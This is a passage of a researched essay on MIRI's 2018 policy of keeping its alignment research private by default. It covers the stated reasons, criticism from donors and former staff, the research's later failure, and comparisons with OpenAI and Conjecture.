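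The policy applied most strictly to a new group of projects, whose technical details MIRI did not plan to share soon. Much of its older programme, *agent foundations*, stayed public. Agent foundations is mathematical work on how a reasoning system can make good decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. In the month of the announcement, MIRI's researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski finished publishing a series of posts called "Embedded Agency". MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) recommended the series as the main introduction to the subject. In its fundraising appeal that winter, MIRI (2018) promised two more papers and advised people who wanted agent foundations jobs to discuss the problems on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

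### Secrecy before the announcement

MIRI had been keeping research private for well over a year by then. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published that April, staff explained that some exploratory work would stay private until at least late 2017. They wanted to avoid hastening artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, because this might leave less time to learn how to make it safe. They also wanted to spare researchers from weighing the risks of each new result. MIRI had done some private research before that, but expected to do more in 2017.

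A footnote to the 2017 update said more generally that research groups should weigh the costs and benefits of publishing anything that could bring AGI sooner. If they were uncertain enough, it said, they should keep the work proprietary unless they had strong reasons to release it. This rule is very close to the 2018 policy, but it applied only to results that might speed up AGI, while the 2018 policy by default covered most of what MIRI discovered.

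MIRI planned to reconsider the arrangement in the autumn of 2017, but the secrecy grew instead. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), published a week after Soares's announcement, dated the increasing use of nondisclosure to early 2017. The private work had also begun to affect how MIRI reported its progress. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), from March of that year, Garrabrant scored each area of research from 1 to 5 but left out anything MIRI did not expect to make public soon.

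The order of the reasons changed between the two announcements. In 2017 the risk of hastening AGI came first, and the time it takes to write papers appeared only in a footnote, where MIRI added that the benefits of writing often outweigh the time spent. In the 2018 summary, the wish to work quickly came first and the danger of advancing AI capabilities came fourth. Soares may not have ranked the list by importance, but someone who read only the 2018 summary could easily underestimate how much the fear of doing harm motivated the practice at first.

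### What the research was for

Soares thought the policy would make little sense to anyone who did not understand *deconfusion*, his word for making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. He was not as clever as they were, but by twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

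Soares believed that people who talked about AI, himself included, were in a similar position, because they used words such as "optimization" without being able to say precisely what they meant. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding involved, so engineers might also produce AGI by trial and error before anyone understood it. MIRI wanted to clear up the confusion first, which is also why Soares did not measure progress by working products. He warned that the new methods were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon".

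Soares disclosed only the outline of the new projects, not how MIRI would carry them out. They grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, Yudkowsky and himself, and Fallenstein had started a forerunner about three years earlier. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains most modern AI by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce errors. Soares wanted a method whose results people could understand and direct from the start. Another aim was to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. MIRI also planned to test some deeper safety problems in software. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

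### The five reasons

MIRI's first reason was that it wanted to reduce existential risk quickly and thought AGI might arrive before anyone knew how to control it.

The second was that outsiders would not get much from unfinished ideas. Soares compared MIRI's work to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism but recorded it in hundreds of pages that few people could use. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced it to a few equations. Physicists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares thought other AI researchers could do the same. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work, so he doubted they were benefiting much.

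The third reason was also speed. MIRI expected to reach important insights sooner if its researchers focused on finding them and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares mentioned start-up founders who had found working in "stealth mode" useful, but he did not consider focus a major argument by itself.

His fourth reason was the first to concern harm. He thought it "not unreasonable to be anxious" that insights from deconfusion might lead to capabilities advances, and he reported that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.

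The fifth reason was that researchers could tell colleagues about an idea at once and check whether it was dangerous only if MIRI wanted to release it. Previously, they had considered the danger before telling colleagues. If a team has fifty ideas that each take an hour to check, and only five are worth publishing, checking before internal discussion takes fifty hours, while checking before publication takes five. Soares wrote that this helped even when the fears turned out to be "paranoid or silly". This approach is safe only if colleagues can keep a secret, including after they leave.

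One of the five reasons describes a hazard, another describes an easier way of dealing with it, and three do not involve hazards. The hazard is more important than this count suggests, because the first three reasons justify not writing papers, which is different from keeping research secret. A group that is too busy to explain its work can still put its rough notes and code online and ignore questions. MIRI's dislike of an audience explains some of its reluctance to do this, since even rough notes attract readers. Only the fear of advancing capabilities explains why MIRI should withhold the notes from someone who asks for them.

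### Predicting where an insight leads

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the fear. One was interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. A computer normally rounds its results, and the errors can build up unnoticed. With interval arithmetic, a user who knows only that a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1 can calculate that its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. This takes extra work, and its only advantage is showing how large the error could be. Discovering it would not help anyone build a faster computer. If MIRI's insights were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible.

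Soares's other example was probability theory. It was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms, although it cannot recognise a cat by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. If MIRI found something similar, other people might use it to build more powerful AI, and he was much less sure that publishing it would do good.

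MIRI could not tell which kind of insight it would find. He argued that it can take five or ten years to see what follows from a new idea, so the organisation should be cautious and delay publishing, perhaps for a very long time. The case for delay is reasonable up to a point, because publication, unlike secrecy, cannot be undone.

However, if nobody can predict where an insight leads, its benefits are unpredictable too. An outsider might use a published result to solve a safety problem that MIRI had never considered. Under the policy, the mere possibility of harm was enough to keep a result private, while a release usually required a specific benefit that somebody had foreseen. That is defensible if unexpected harms are likely to outweigh unexpected benefits. Soares did not argue for this directly, and said he was only trying to convey what he believed, not to persuade every rational person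 to do the same.

Soares's second and fourth reasons also seem to conflict, since outsiders could hardly use MIRI's ideas to advance capabilities if the ideas were too confused for them to use. The best answer is that the reasons apply at different times. Early ideas, like Faraday's notes, are useless to most people and therefore fairly safe, while finished ones, like Maxwell's equations, can be used by anyone. The danger is therefore greatest when the research is good enough to help AI developers, the people MIRI ultimately wanted to reach. Soares accepted that the findings would eventually have to "go out into the world". He hoped that a future MIRI would be better able to decide what to release and to whom, and suggested that it might share some results only with other closed safety groups.

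### Checking old results for danger

In a passage Soares quoted, Anna Salamon, then a MIRI board member, said that MIRI had already "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, which she called "an even more extreme example". She thought this caution would look absurd to anyone who did not understand deconfusion, since logical induction involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

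Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to claims, including mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi might reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 10%. MIRI (2016) described its algorithm as learning to make such judgements faster than it could deduce the answers. According to MIRI's list of publications, a draft of the short version was online by 6 August 2016, and the full paper followed on 12 September.

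Salamon did not say when the checks took place, who did them or what they looked for. The date matters most for timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky outlined on LessWrong in August 2009, four months before the earliest saved copy of Bostrom's draft. If the check came before that outline, it is another example of the institute sorting its ideas by danger, probably before it had Bostrom's term. It would also help explain why Salamon's 2009 recruitment notice called decision theory "non-dangerous". But she mentioned the checks in 2018, and may have meant a later, fuller publication of the theory.

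In July 2010 Roko used this supposedly harmless theory to construct his threat. The threat distressed readers, a harm that probably no one had been watching for. The episode supports Soares's claim that it is hard to see where an idea will lead, but it also suggests that a careful check before release may protect less than it seems to.

### AGI soon or AGI late

Soares acknowledged that the danger of advancing capabilities depends on when AGI will arrive. If existing methods were close to producing it, MIRI's theories would not have time to influence capabilities research, so the danger would be small. Most of the benefit of MIRI's work would then come from applying it directly to those methods. MIRI's staff disagreed about the date. In the 2017 update, they had collectively given a medium-to-high probability to nobody having built AGI by 2035, though they thought earlier dates more likely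 than they had a year or two before. Soares therefore did not want to rely on a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

The strength of his five reasons for secrecy depends on when AGI arrives, and no single date makes all of them strong. If AGI is near, MIRI has to hurry and has little time to write papers, but it also has less reason to fear that a published idea will do harm. Waiting ten years to learn whether an insight is safe would mean never using it. If AGI is far away, MIRI has more reason to fear that publishing will advance AI capabilities, but it has less need to hurry, and other safety researchers have more time to build on what it publishes.

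MIRI had to act without knowing when AGI would arrive, so this does not show that the policy was wrong. But a lot depended on how well MIRI could release results. If AGI began to look close, somebody would have to notice, go through the private results and publish the useful ones quickly. A default of secrecy makes that harder, because results stay private unless somebody decides to release them.

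### Thinking freely in closed rooms

Soares also argued that concern about sharing ideas safely was limiting researchers' own thinking. He said that many of MIRI's staff, himself included, avoided having insights in areas where they had not yet thought through the implications for capabilities, usually because doing so took so much effort. By looking only for ideas they could safely share with everyone, they were giving up every idea that was "only probably safe". He thought these might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

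MIRI tried setting up retreats and rooms in which everyone knew that ideas would stay private. Researchers reported that they could think more freely and that their brainstorming ranged more widely. Soares called this an empirical observation, but he gave no figures and described no comparison with similar meetings whose results were public. Retreats also get people away from email and routine work, and Soares himself thought that closed rooms helped by relieving people of the need to imagine how their research would look to others. The reports therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from no longer fearing a dangerous discovery, or whether the ideas were better.

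The account is a believable description of how cautious people think. It also implies, surprisingly, that MIRI used secrecy to let its researchers explore more of the ideas that might be dangerous, whereas Bill Joy wanted scientists to give up dangerous research. This was a sensible way to separate discovery from publication as long as the ideas never leaked, but if they did, the policy could have produced hazards that a more inhibited group would have avoided.

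### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. Its insights would no longer speed up other people's work. It would get less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. Donors would have less evidence of whether its work deserved support. Finally, keeping secrets would create social and logistical difficulties.

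He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to offset the harm to recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing other researchers down, but MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks in full. Elsewhere in the post, he was more sympathetic to the few outsiders who were working on deconfusion themselves. The policy would make it harder to collaborate with them, which he called "a real cost and not worth dismissing". How the policy actually harmed and benefited MIRI became clearer only after 2020.

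He wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy for most of its research "years ago". Two things had since changed. MIRI no longer thought that outreach was what it did best, as it had before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that brought many AI researchers into discussions of safety. It also had more money, which made it easier to show donors less of its work. MIRI reported raising about $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and spending just under $2.1 million. About 42% of the contributions were in cryptocurrency, including $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum.

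Money explains MIRI's general nondisclosure policy better than it explains the first steps toward secrecy. MIRI had already decided to keep its exploratory work private by April 2017, when the latest full-year total it could report was $2.29 million. Still, Soares's explanation implies that MIRI had found secrecy attractive for some time but had been unable to afford it. He did not suggest that anyone had recently discovered a new kind of danger or a new way to describe one.

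### First reactions

Rob Bensinger linked to the announcement on LessWrong the same day, in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). None of the post's twelve comments contains "information hazard" or "infohazard", and none accuses MIRI of hiding a lack of results.

Ben Pace, who wrote four of them, thought that secrecy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building up a research field, but made sense for a group that wanted only to make progress. The argument about focus, which Soares had considered minor, convinced him. Pace quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the three years he spent working alone, which taught him to follow his own questions instead of the consensus. This is a good example of the benefits of isolation, but Grothendieck was not withholding his results for safety reasons.

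Another commenter, Davidmanheim, recognised the problem of walls inside researchers' heads. He wrote that people in biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats because doing so could prompt "bad actors to look into those things". He was describing an attention hazard, though he did not use the term.

The objections were mostly practical. A user called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI does, expected to find it frustrating to spend years duplicating insights that MIRI already had, though he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had not considered future recruits. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to study its work now, and would then arrive already thinking along the right lines. Hobson agreed that MIRI should not broadcast its discussions live, but suggested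 that it put material online once it understood an area well enough to be confident that the material was safe. He thought formal papers were unnecessary because dedicated readers would make do with "any rough scraps". His proposal addresses the complaint that writing takes too long, but not the worry that nobody can tell for years what is safe.

John_Maxwell's comments were an example of the feedback that MIRI stood to lose. He noticed that its researchers used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought these had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by using the same word for both. This was an outsider's attempt at deconfusion, and he could make it only because Soares had published a sample of his reasoning. He also recommended having several independent safety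 teams, much as NASA has separate teams write the same software so that they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Secrecy could help keep such teams independent, but they would eventually have to share their work to compare it.

The press treated the announcement as a break with scientific custom. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the most extreme reaction to dangerous research that its reporters had seen. "Radio silent" was an exaggeration, since MIRI was publishing a lot of agent foundations work that month. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

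### Whose vocabulary was it?

MIRI's staff did not use Bostrom's term "information hazard" in the announcement, in the 2017 update that first explained the private research, or in the November newsletter. They knew the term well, since Yudkowsky and Bensinger had both used it when writing about LessWrong's moderation. They may have avoided it because many readers by then associated it with Roko's basilisk, which could have made MIRI's reasons harder to explain. This is a guess, because Soares did not comment on his choice of words.

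MIRI also used other terms for secrecy. In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) listed "strong opsec" and "research closure" among the qualities a project would need to build AGI responsibly. Yudkowsky had written about such projects at greater length the month before, in a document that LessWrong published years later as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). "Opsec" is short for operational security, which means keeping useful information from an adversary. These terms come from espionage and the military, and "stealth mode" comes from start-ups. The commenter who explained the policy to Hubinger's readers called it "risk-based nondisclosure" and did not mention information hazards, though it would have been natural to do so there.

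Bostrom's influence appears in the announcement, though not through the typology. Soares recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an example of successful deconfusion. He also wanted MIRI to keep "differential technological development" in mind when deciding which findings to develop further. Convergence Analysis credits Bostrom with this idea, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom had been using the phrase since 2002, so its use here doesn't show that anyone at MIRI had consulted his later paper on information hazards.

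Bostrom's typology can still describe part of the policy. The fear that alignment research might advance capabilities is a development hazard. It is also mostly an idea hazard, because Soares was worried about general concepts that other people could build on rather than detailed designs. If MIRI's reputation led people to take an obscure idea more seriously, publication would create an attention hazard too. The first three reasons fall outside the typology because being in a hurry is not a risk that comes from spreading information. The fifth also falls outside it because it is a procedure for dealing with a hazard.

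Soares decided what to release by how finished the research was and by whether it resembled interval arithmetic or probability theory, rather than by these distinctions. He did not, for example, propose that MIRI publish detailed results that nobody could generalise while holding back broad ideas, or that it treat well-known ideas differently from new ones. His contrast between interval arithmetic and probability theory is close to Bostrom's concern with development hazards, but Soares explained it from scratch. His list of costs omits Bostrom's two main warnings about suppression, that it can draw attention to what it hides and that it can give status to insiders, unless he meant "social costs" to include them.

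In the discussion below *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), two commenters reduced the policy to the one reason that concerned danger, although in 2018 Soares had put three others ahead of it. One, who wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, understood that it had withheld most of its work "for fear of infohazards". The other, a MIRI employee (apparently Duncan Sabien), did not use that word but replied that MIRI had indeed adopted closed research years earlier because it feared "accelerating progress" towards superintelligence. The employee added that this was not why MIRI did not publish complete lists.

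## What did MIRI's secrecy cost, and what came of the research?

In December 2020 MIRI stopped concentrating on the undisclosed research it had begun in 2017, and Soares wrote that the main project had "largely failed". He had expected secrecy to make hiring harder and leave donors with less evidence, but MIRI still grew and raised millions of dollars. Donors found the work very hard to assess, and one former researcher believed the secrecy had harmed her. It is much harder to say whether the secrecy prevented any harm, because outsiders have never seen the ideas MIRI was protecting.

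### The verdict on the research

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the research had "failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. The project that had most excited him was the search for a practical alternative to gradient descent. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong.

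Slow progress was part of the problem. Soares thought alignment researchers had to succeed before AGI arrived, so a project that moved too slowly was worth dropping even if it might eventually have succeeded. Some of the project's researchers left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put the news more mildly to subscribers, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected" and a search for new approaches.

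An employee was blunter five years later, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, giving a personal opinion that the "research push of 2020/2021" was the right bet but "resulted in (essentially) nothing". These dates are later than Soares's, but the employee probably meant the last phase of the same work, which MIRI continued on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

None of this shows that secrecy caused the failure, since ambitious research often fails in public too. But secrecy limited who could help find the fault. In 2018 a commenter on Bensinger's post doubted the basic idea after reading only Soares's outline. The commenter argued that a program that recognises cats will be very complicated whatever kind of model it uses, then wondered whether people could build it from small, reusable parts, each simple enough for a person to understand. MIRI's researchers may have already considered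 both points, but the commenter had no way to find out.

MIRI published other work in these years. It thought its most interesting public results of 2020 were Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* and Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism*. Cartesian frames are a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities one can consider. It would be unfair to compare these results with the secret project, because MIRI chose what to publish and warned that its public work was unrepresentative.

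Seclusion, as well as confidentiality, may have made MIRI's closed retreats seem so productive. During the pandemic in 2020, many of its researchers lived and worked together in quiet rural areas and were surprised by how much it helped. MIRI suspected that some of the energy of retreats came from novelty and a fixed end date, but hoped to reproduce the rest in an everyday workplace.

### What donors could judge

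The best record of how an outsider coped with the policy is a series of annual reviews by a donor who writes as Larks. Larks compared AI safety organisations' research with their budgets to help other donors decide where to give. In 2017 Larks was already worried that MIRI might do valuable work that outsiders could not follow, because it was posting so many results informally instead of writing papers. In 2018, a month after Soares's announcement, Larks found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, with a few exceptions, and called this "very awkward to deal with".

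Larks thought donors faced a dilemma. Refusing to pay for secret work would give researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas for money, but paying anyone who asked to be trusted would let charlatans take advantage of donors. MIRI might have been silent to protect the world, or because it had failed to produce anything publishable, enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets, or was doing something bad. Larks called the dangerous ideas "infohazards", a word that Soares had avoided.

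Larks considered two solutions. The first was to fund only people of impeccable moral character, but Larks did not think this described MIRI or many other organisations. The second was for large donors to inspect the secret work and vouch for it to small donors, but Larks had not heard of MIRI having such an arrangement.

Larks's opinion had hardly changed by the 2019 review, where Larks added that talented recluses have often spent years on pointless work. Larks also gave little weight to MIRI's admission that progress had been slow, reasoning that organisations' reports about themselves mostly reflect how strongly they like to promote themselves. In hindsight this was a mistake, because the admission was accurate and was one of the few pieces of evidence outsiders had about the secret work.

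A commenter pointed out that Larks worried both that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding the field's best research. Both can't be true, but someone who can't see the work can reasonably worry about either. The commenter trusted MIRI but feared an unpleasant surprise in about five years, when it might reveal that it had long considered the research doomed. MIRI announced the failure roughly a year after the comment and gave some warning first, so the surprise was smaller than the commenter had feared.

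Another commenter, whose research MIRI funded, argued that donors can judge an organisation by its public output even if it keeps some work secret. This is right only if a productive group would usually have something safe to publish. Suppose a donor thinks a secretive group has a 30% chance of being productive. If a productive group has a 50% chance of publishing something each year and an unproductive one has a 10% chance, a year of silence lowers the donor's estimate to about 19%, and a second year lowers it to about 12%. But if both kinds of group keep everything private, the estimate stays at 30% however long the silence lasts. MIRI's policy was closer to the second case because it kept even harmless results private by default.

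### Large grants and a few rich supporters

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years and planned to cover about half of MIRI's budget. By Larks's account, it did so largely because one reviewer was impressed by logical induction, a result that MIRI had published. Open Philanthropy had thought much less of MIRI's earlier research. Daniel Dewey, who led its grants for technical AI work, saw only about a 10% chance that MIRI's theoretical programme would be very helpful, which can still justify a grant if success would be valuable enough.

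Once the new work was secret, funders had to guess its quality from the old work. Soares (2018) encouraged this in *2018 Update* by writing that people who were not excited by logical induction probably would not be excited by the new research either. The guess was reasonable in 2018, but it became less reliable each year that MIRI published no comparable result. Even so, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and other contributors gave about $1.1 million.

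MIRI's spending rose from about $3.75 million in 2018 to $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest. Only part of the roughly $17 million it spent over those three years went to the failed project, since the total also covered public research, administration and moving staff during the pandemic. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* was its first in six years because supporters had given so much in 2020 and 2021. One of the largest contributors listed on MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page is an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who gave in both 2018 and 2021. A few rich supporters kept MIRI going, so it didn't need to persuade people like Larks.

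MIRI needed donations from the wider public again in December 2025, when it set a target of $6 million. It received $1.8 million from small donors and another $1.6 million in matching funds, or 57% of the target. Secrecy may have discouraged some donors. One potential donor asked how many hours had gone into the projects that MIRI considered too dangerous to describe, what kind of projects they were, and whether they were still active. But most of MIRI's work was public by then, and past donors may not have wanted to fund its new campaign, so the shortfall is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy.

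The employee's reply gave a different reason for telling donors little. MIRI wanted supporters who would let it try strange things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. That reason applies even if the research isn't dangerous, and MIRI still wanted this freedom after research had become a small part of its work.

Recruitment went better than Soares had expected. At the end of 2017, MIRI wanted to hire about ten researchers in two years. By December 2019 it had eight more researchers and a ninth due to join, which would bring the team to twenty. It might have found more people, or different ones, if candidates could have read the work. Money probably helped make up for the secrecy.

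In 2019 Larks suspected another harm from secrecy, that it had worsened MIRI's isolation from academics. Two academic philosophers had criticised MIRI's decision theory. Larks thought they had missed the theory's point but had shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work that MIRI criticised. MIRI answered that a leading philosophy journal had accepted one of its papers. MIRI's decision theory was mostly public, so the misunderstandings are better evidence of poor contact with academics than of harm from secrecy.

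### Secrecy between colleagues

The most serious criticism came from Jessica Taylor, who worked on logical induction and other theory at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In October 2021, Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques at workshops. The post was prompted by a former member's account of the psychological harm she suffered at Leverage Research, another ambitious Bay Area group. Taylor thought that much of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

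She left more than a year before Soares announced the policy, so she was describing the first period of secrecy rather than the final rule. She recalled that many colleagues were working on secret projects she learned almost nothing about. Researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

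People also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, arguing that a serious conversation about the subject among rationalists would bring AGI closer. She wrote that nobody had pressed her to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but that she was afraid to criticise MIRI in public.

Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She acknowledged that psychedelic drugs were involved. During the episode she believed that she had destroyed parts of the world and might hurt people by moving. She asked whether this was surprising after people had encouraged her for more than a year to take seriously the idea that a blog post could destroy the world. She described the instructions and conversations from memory, and others remembered some of them differently. The link between them and her illness is a plausible inference,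 since delusions often draw on a person's worries, but it does not show that she would have stayed well in a more open workplace.

Soares remembered the rules as coming from the researchers. Several of them wanted to do closed work, he wrote, and this led to long discussions about whether privacy covered the results, the direction of the research, or even the names of the people involved. He told them to come to him if they were having trouble because he wanted them to stop debating privacy and return to research. He also thought Taylor had misread his views and had felt pressured despite his considerable efforts to prevent it.

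Taylor corrected several passages in response, but she maintained that she had heard about the rule from MIRI's leadership at a meeting. She had objected, and thought MIRI might then have changed the rule. She added that in a recent conversation Yudkowsky had not disputed that it was the policy at some point. Another participant found so many misunderstandings in her paraphrases that they now considered any such summary more likely wrong than right.

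Soares and Taylor both described a workplace in which people were unsure whether they could tell colleagues who was on their project. They disagreed about who wanted this secrecy and how much pressure there was.

Scott Alexander disputed Taylor's explanation of her illness. She had mentioned at least three other people in the same social circle who spent time in psychiatric hospitals, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. Alexander attributed most of these cases to a group of MIRI's critics that Taylor had belonged to, which he said encouraged psychedelic drugs and distrust of institutions. He thought MIRI had been right to worry about her and to suggest ordinary medical treatment, as it apparently did. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this, and that as a psychiatrist he was biased.

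Alexander's comment changed how readers saw the post. Taylor (2021) reported in *Occupational Infohazards*, a follow-up that December, that the post's score had fallen from above 200 to 61, while his comment had reached 382. But Alexander mainly addressed what had caused the breakdowns, and even if he was right about that, Taylor could still be right that MIRI told its researchers not to ask about one another's work.

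That instruction is hard to reconcile with Soares's claim in 2018 that the policy let researchers share ideas with colleagues immediately. MIRI may have relaxed its internal rules by then, or its practice may have varied between projects. One commenter on Taylor's post thought it sensible to keep clever ideas about building AGI off the internet but "nuts" to keep them from colleagues who understood the danger. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* similarly argues for a central organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and says that MIRI had not lived up to its potential as one.

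Others thought Taylor's comparison with Leverage went too far. One commenter, who had recently spoken to many people about Leverage, believed its secrecy and fear of leaks were drastically worse than anywhere else in the community, though MIRI might have controlled information more than they had realised. Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

Some confidentiality continued as personal agreements. People who later did research with Soares wrote that not sharing his ideas was a condition of working with him. They then clarified that he had demanded this only in a couple of cases and that they had otherwise preferred to ask him before sharing. Another person in that discussion considered such agreements fair because people could decline them, but had heard from a few who felt MIRI's confidentiality norms had harmed them.

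### From secret research to public warnings

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, talking to other safety researchers and writing up its general views. Soares and Yudkowsky found no other line of research that gave them much hope. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, announced in 2024 that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communication over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to stop the development of AI more capable than people. Bourgon thought this was unlikely to work, but more likely to than the alternatives. One colleague argued in a footnote that MIRI could contribute more through research.

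The new strategy reversed some of the old caution. By Taylor's account, people at MIRI in 2017 had treated a blog post about the arrival of AGI as dangerous. Bourgon later published a poll in which MIRI's own researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. The earlier advice may still have been right, because by 2023 ChatGPT had made AI famous and one more forecast could draw little extra attention to it.

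Several researchers who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI had to look for support elsewhere. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one participant complained that the field still had no institutional home and that a network set up for former MIRI staff had received relatively little money. The researchers' work had mostly been public, so they could at least show it to new funders, which someone who had spent those years on an undisclosed project could not easily do.

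By December 2025 MIRI had about seven people working on communication, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a separate team studying how governments could monitor and halt AI development. It still supported some alignment research, which it describes on its *Research* page as "a fairly small part of our activities". The three alignment papers featured there, on logical induction, AI that accepts correction, and cooperation between programs, describe results from before the secret programme.

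MIRI's Technical Governance Team publishes openly. In August and September 2026, its *MIRI TGT Blog* carried posts on verifying the use of computing power and on how newcomers can start similar research. MIRI's latest announcements that autumn were also about communication and policy, including a news service called AI StopWatch and a memo on China's willingness to negotiate.

None of these announcements repeals or restates the nondisclosure rule, and the employee who discussed it in December 2025 did not say that it had ended. The rule may still cover the remaining alignment research, but it no longer governs most of MIRI's work, which is meant to persuade governments and the public and so has to be shared with them.

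After the failure, Soares still thought secrecy could be necessary. Writing as So8res, he argued that even interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems, might produce serious capabilities advances before it makes AI safe. Researchers would then need to work privately. He said he would be enthusiastic about a network of people in different organisations who studied modern AI and kept private any insights that could advance it.

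### Did the secrecy prevent any harm?

The secrecy prevented harm only if MIRI had an idea that could make AI more powerful and someone outside was likely to notice it, understand it and use it sooner than they would have found it alone. The failure of the research makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because a method that is useless for making AI safe can still help make it more capable.

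Whether secrecy mattered depends largely on why the project failed, which Soares did not know. If the theory was wrong, there was probably little to steal. If the theory was sound and MIRI was too slow or too small to carry it out, a rich AI company might have succeeded with the same idea, and secrecy could have mattered a great deal. But in that case publication might also have helped safety researchers most, because they too could have finished the work.

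AI companies have since made enormous progress with gradient descent, so they evidently did not need MIRI's alternative. But their progress does not show how they would have used the alternative if they had known about it, or whether it would have sped them up.

Outsiders cannot infer from an absence of damage that MIRI's secrecy prevented harm, because there would also have been no damage if the ideas were harmless. MIRI's staff know what the ideas were, but even they can only guess what other people would have done with them.

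If someone else independently publishes one of MIRI's withheld ideas, MIRI could show when it had the idea, and everyone could see whether AI developers find it useful. MIRI could also submit its old results for confidential review by outsiders, ideally people who build AI systems, since they would know best whether an idea was new and practical.

The research MIRI did publish offers another way to test whether it overestimated the danger of its work. Soares thought it could take five or ten years to see where an insight leads, and MIRI released logical induction ten years ago. An outsider could trace who has used it and whether any of them were making AI more powerful. If hardly any were, that would suggest MIRI overestimated the danger of similar work, although it released only the results it had judged safe.

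Larks knew of at least one occasion in 2010 when MIRI decided not to publish a result, for reasons like those it gave in 2018. As far as Larks knew eight years later, MIRI had never released it, and perhaps everyone had forgotten about it.

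## Did organisations with and without the term adopt different secrecy rules?

The rules differed considerably, but use of the term explains little of the difference. OpenAI, which did not use Bostrom's term, published the method behind a language model but withheld the model itself. It therefore treated a general idea and a specific product differently, much as his typology does. Conjecture, an AI company in London, put "infohazard" in the title of its policy and guarded against more of the problems Bostrom described than OpenAI or MIRI did, without mentioning him. The three organisations were also worried about different dangers, and their staff knew one another.

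### OpenAI's forecast

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to make AGI benefit everyone. It published a charter in April 2018, seven months before Soares announced MIRI's policy. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research at the time but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

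This was a forecast rather than a rule, since OpenAI did not explain who would decide what to withhold or how. But OpenAI did separate safety research, which it meant to share, from research that might be dangerous. MIRI could not easily separate the two, because it feared that its safety research would help people build more powerful AI.

### GPT-2

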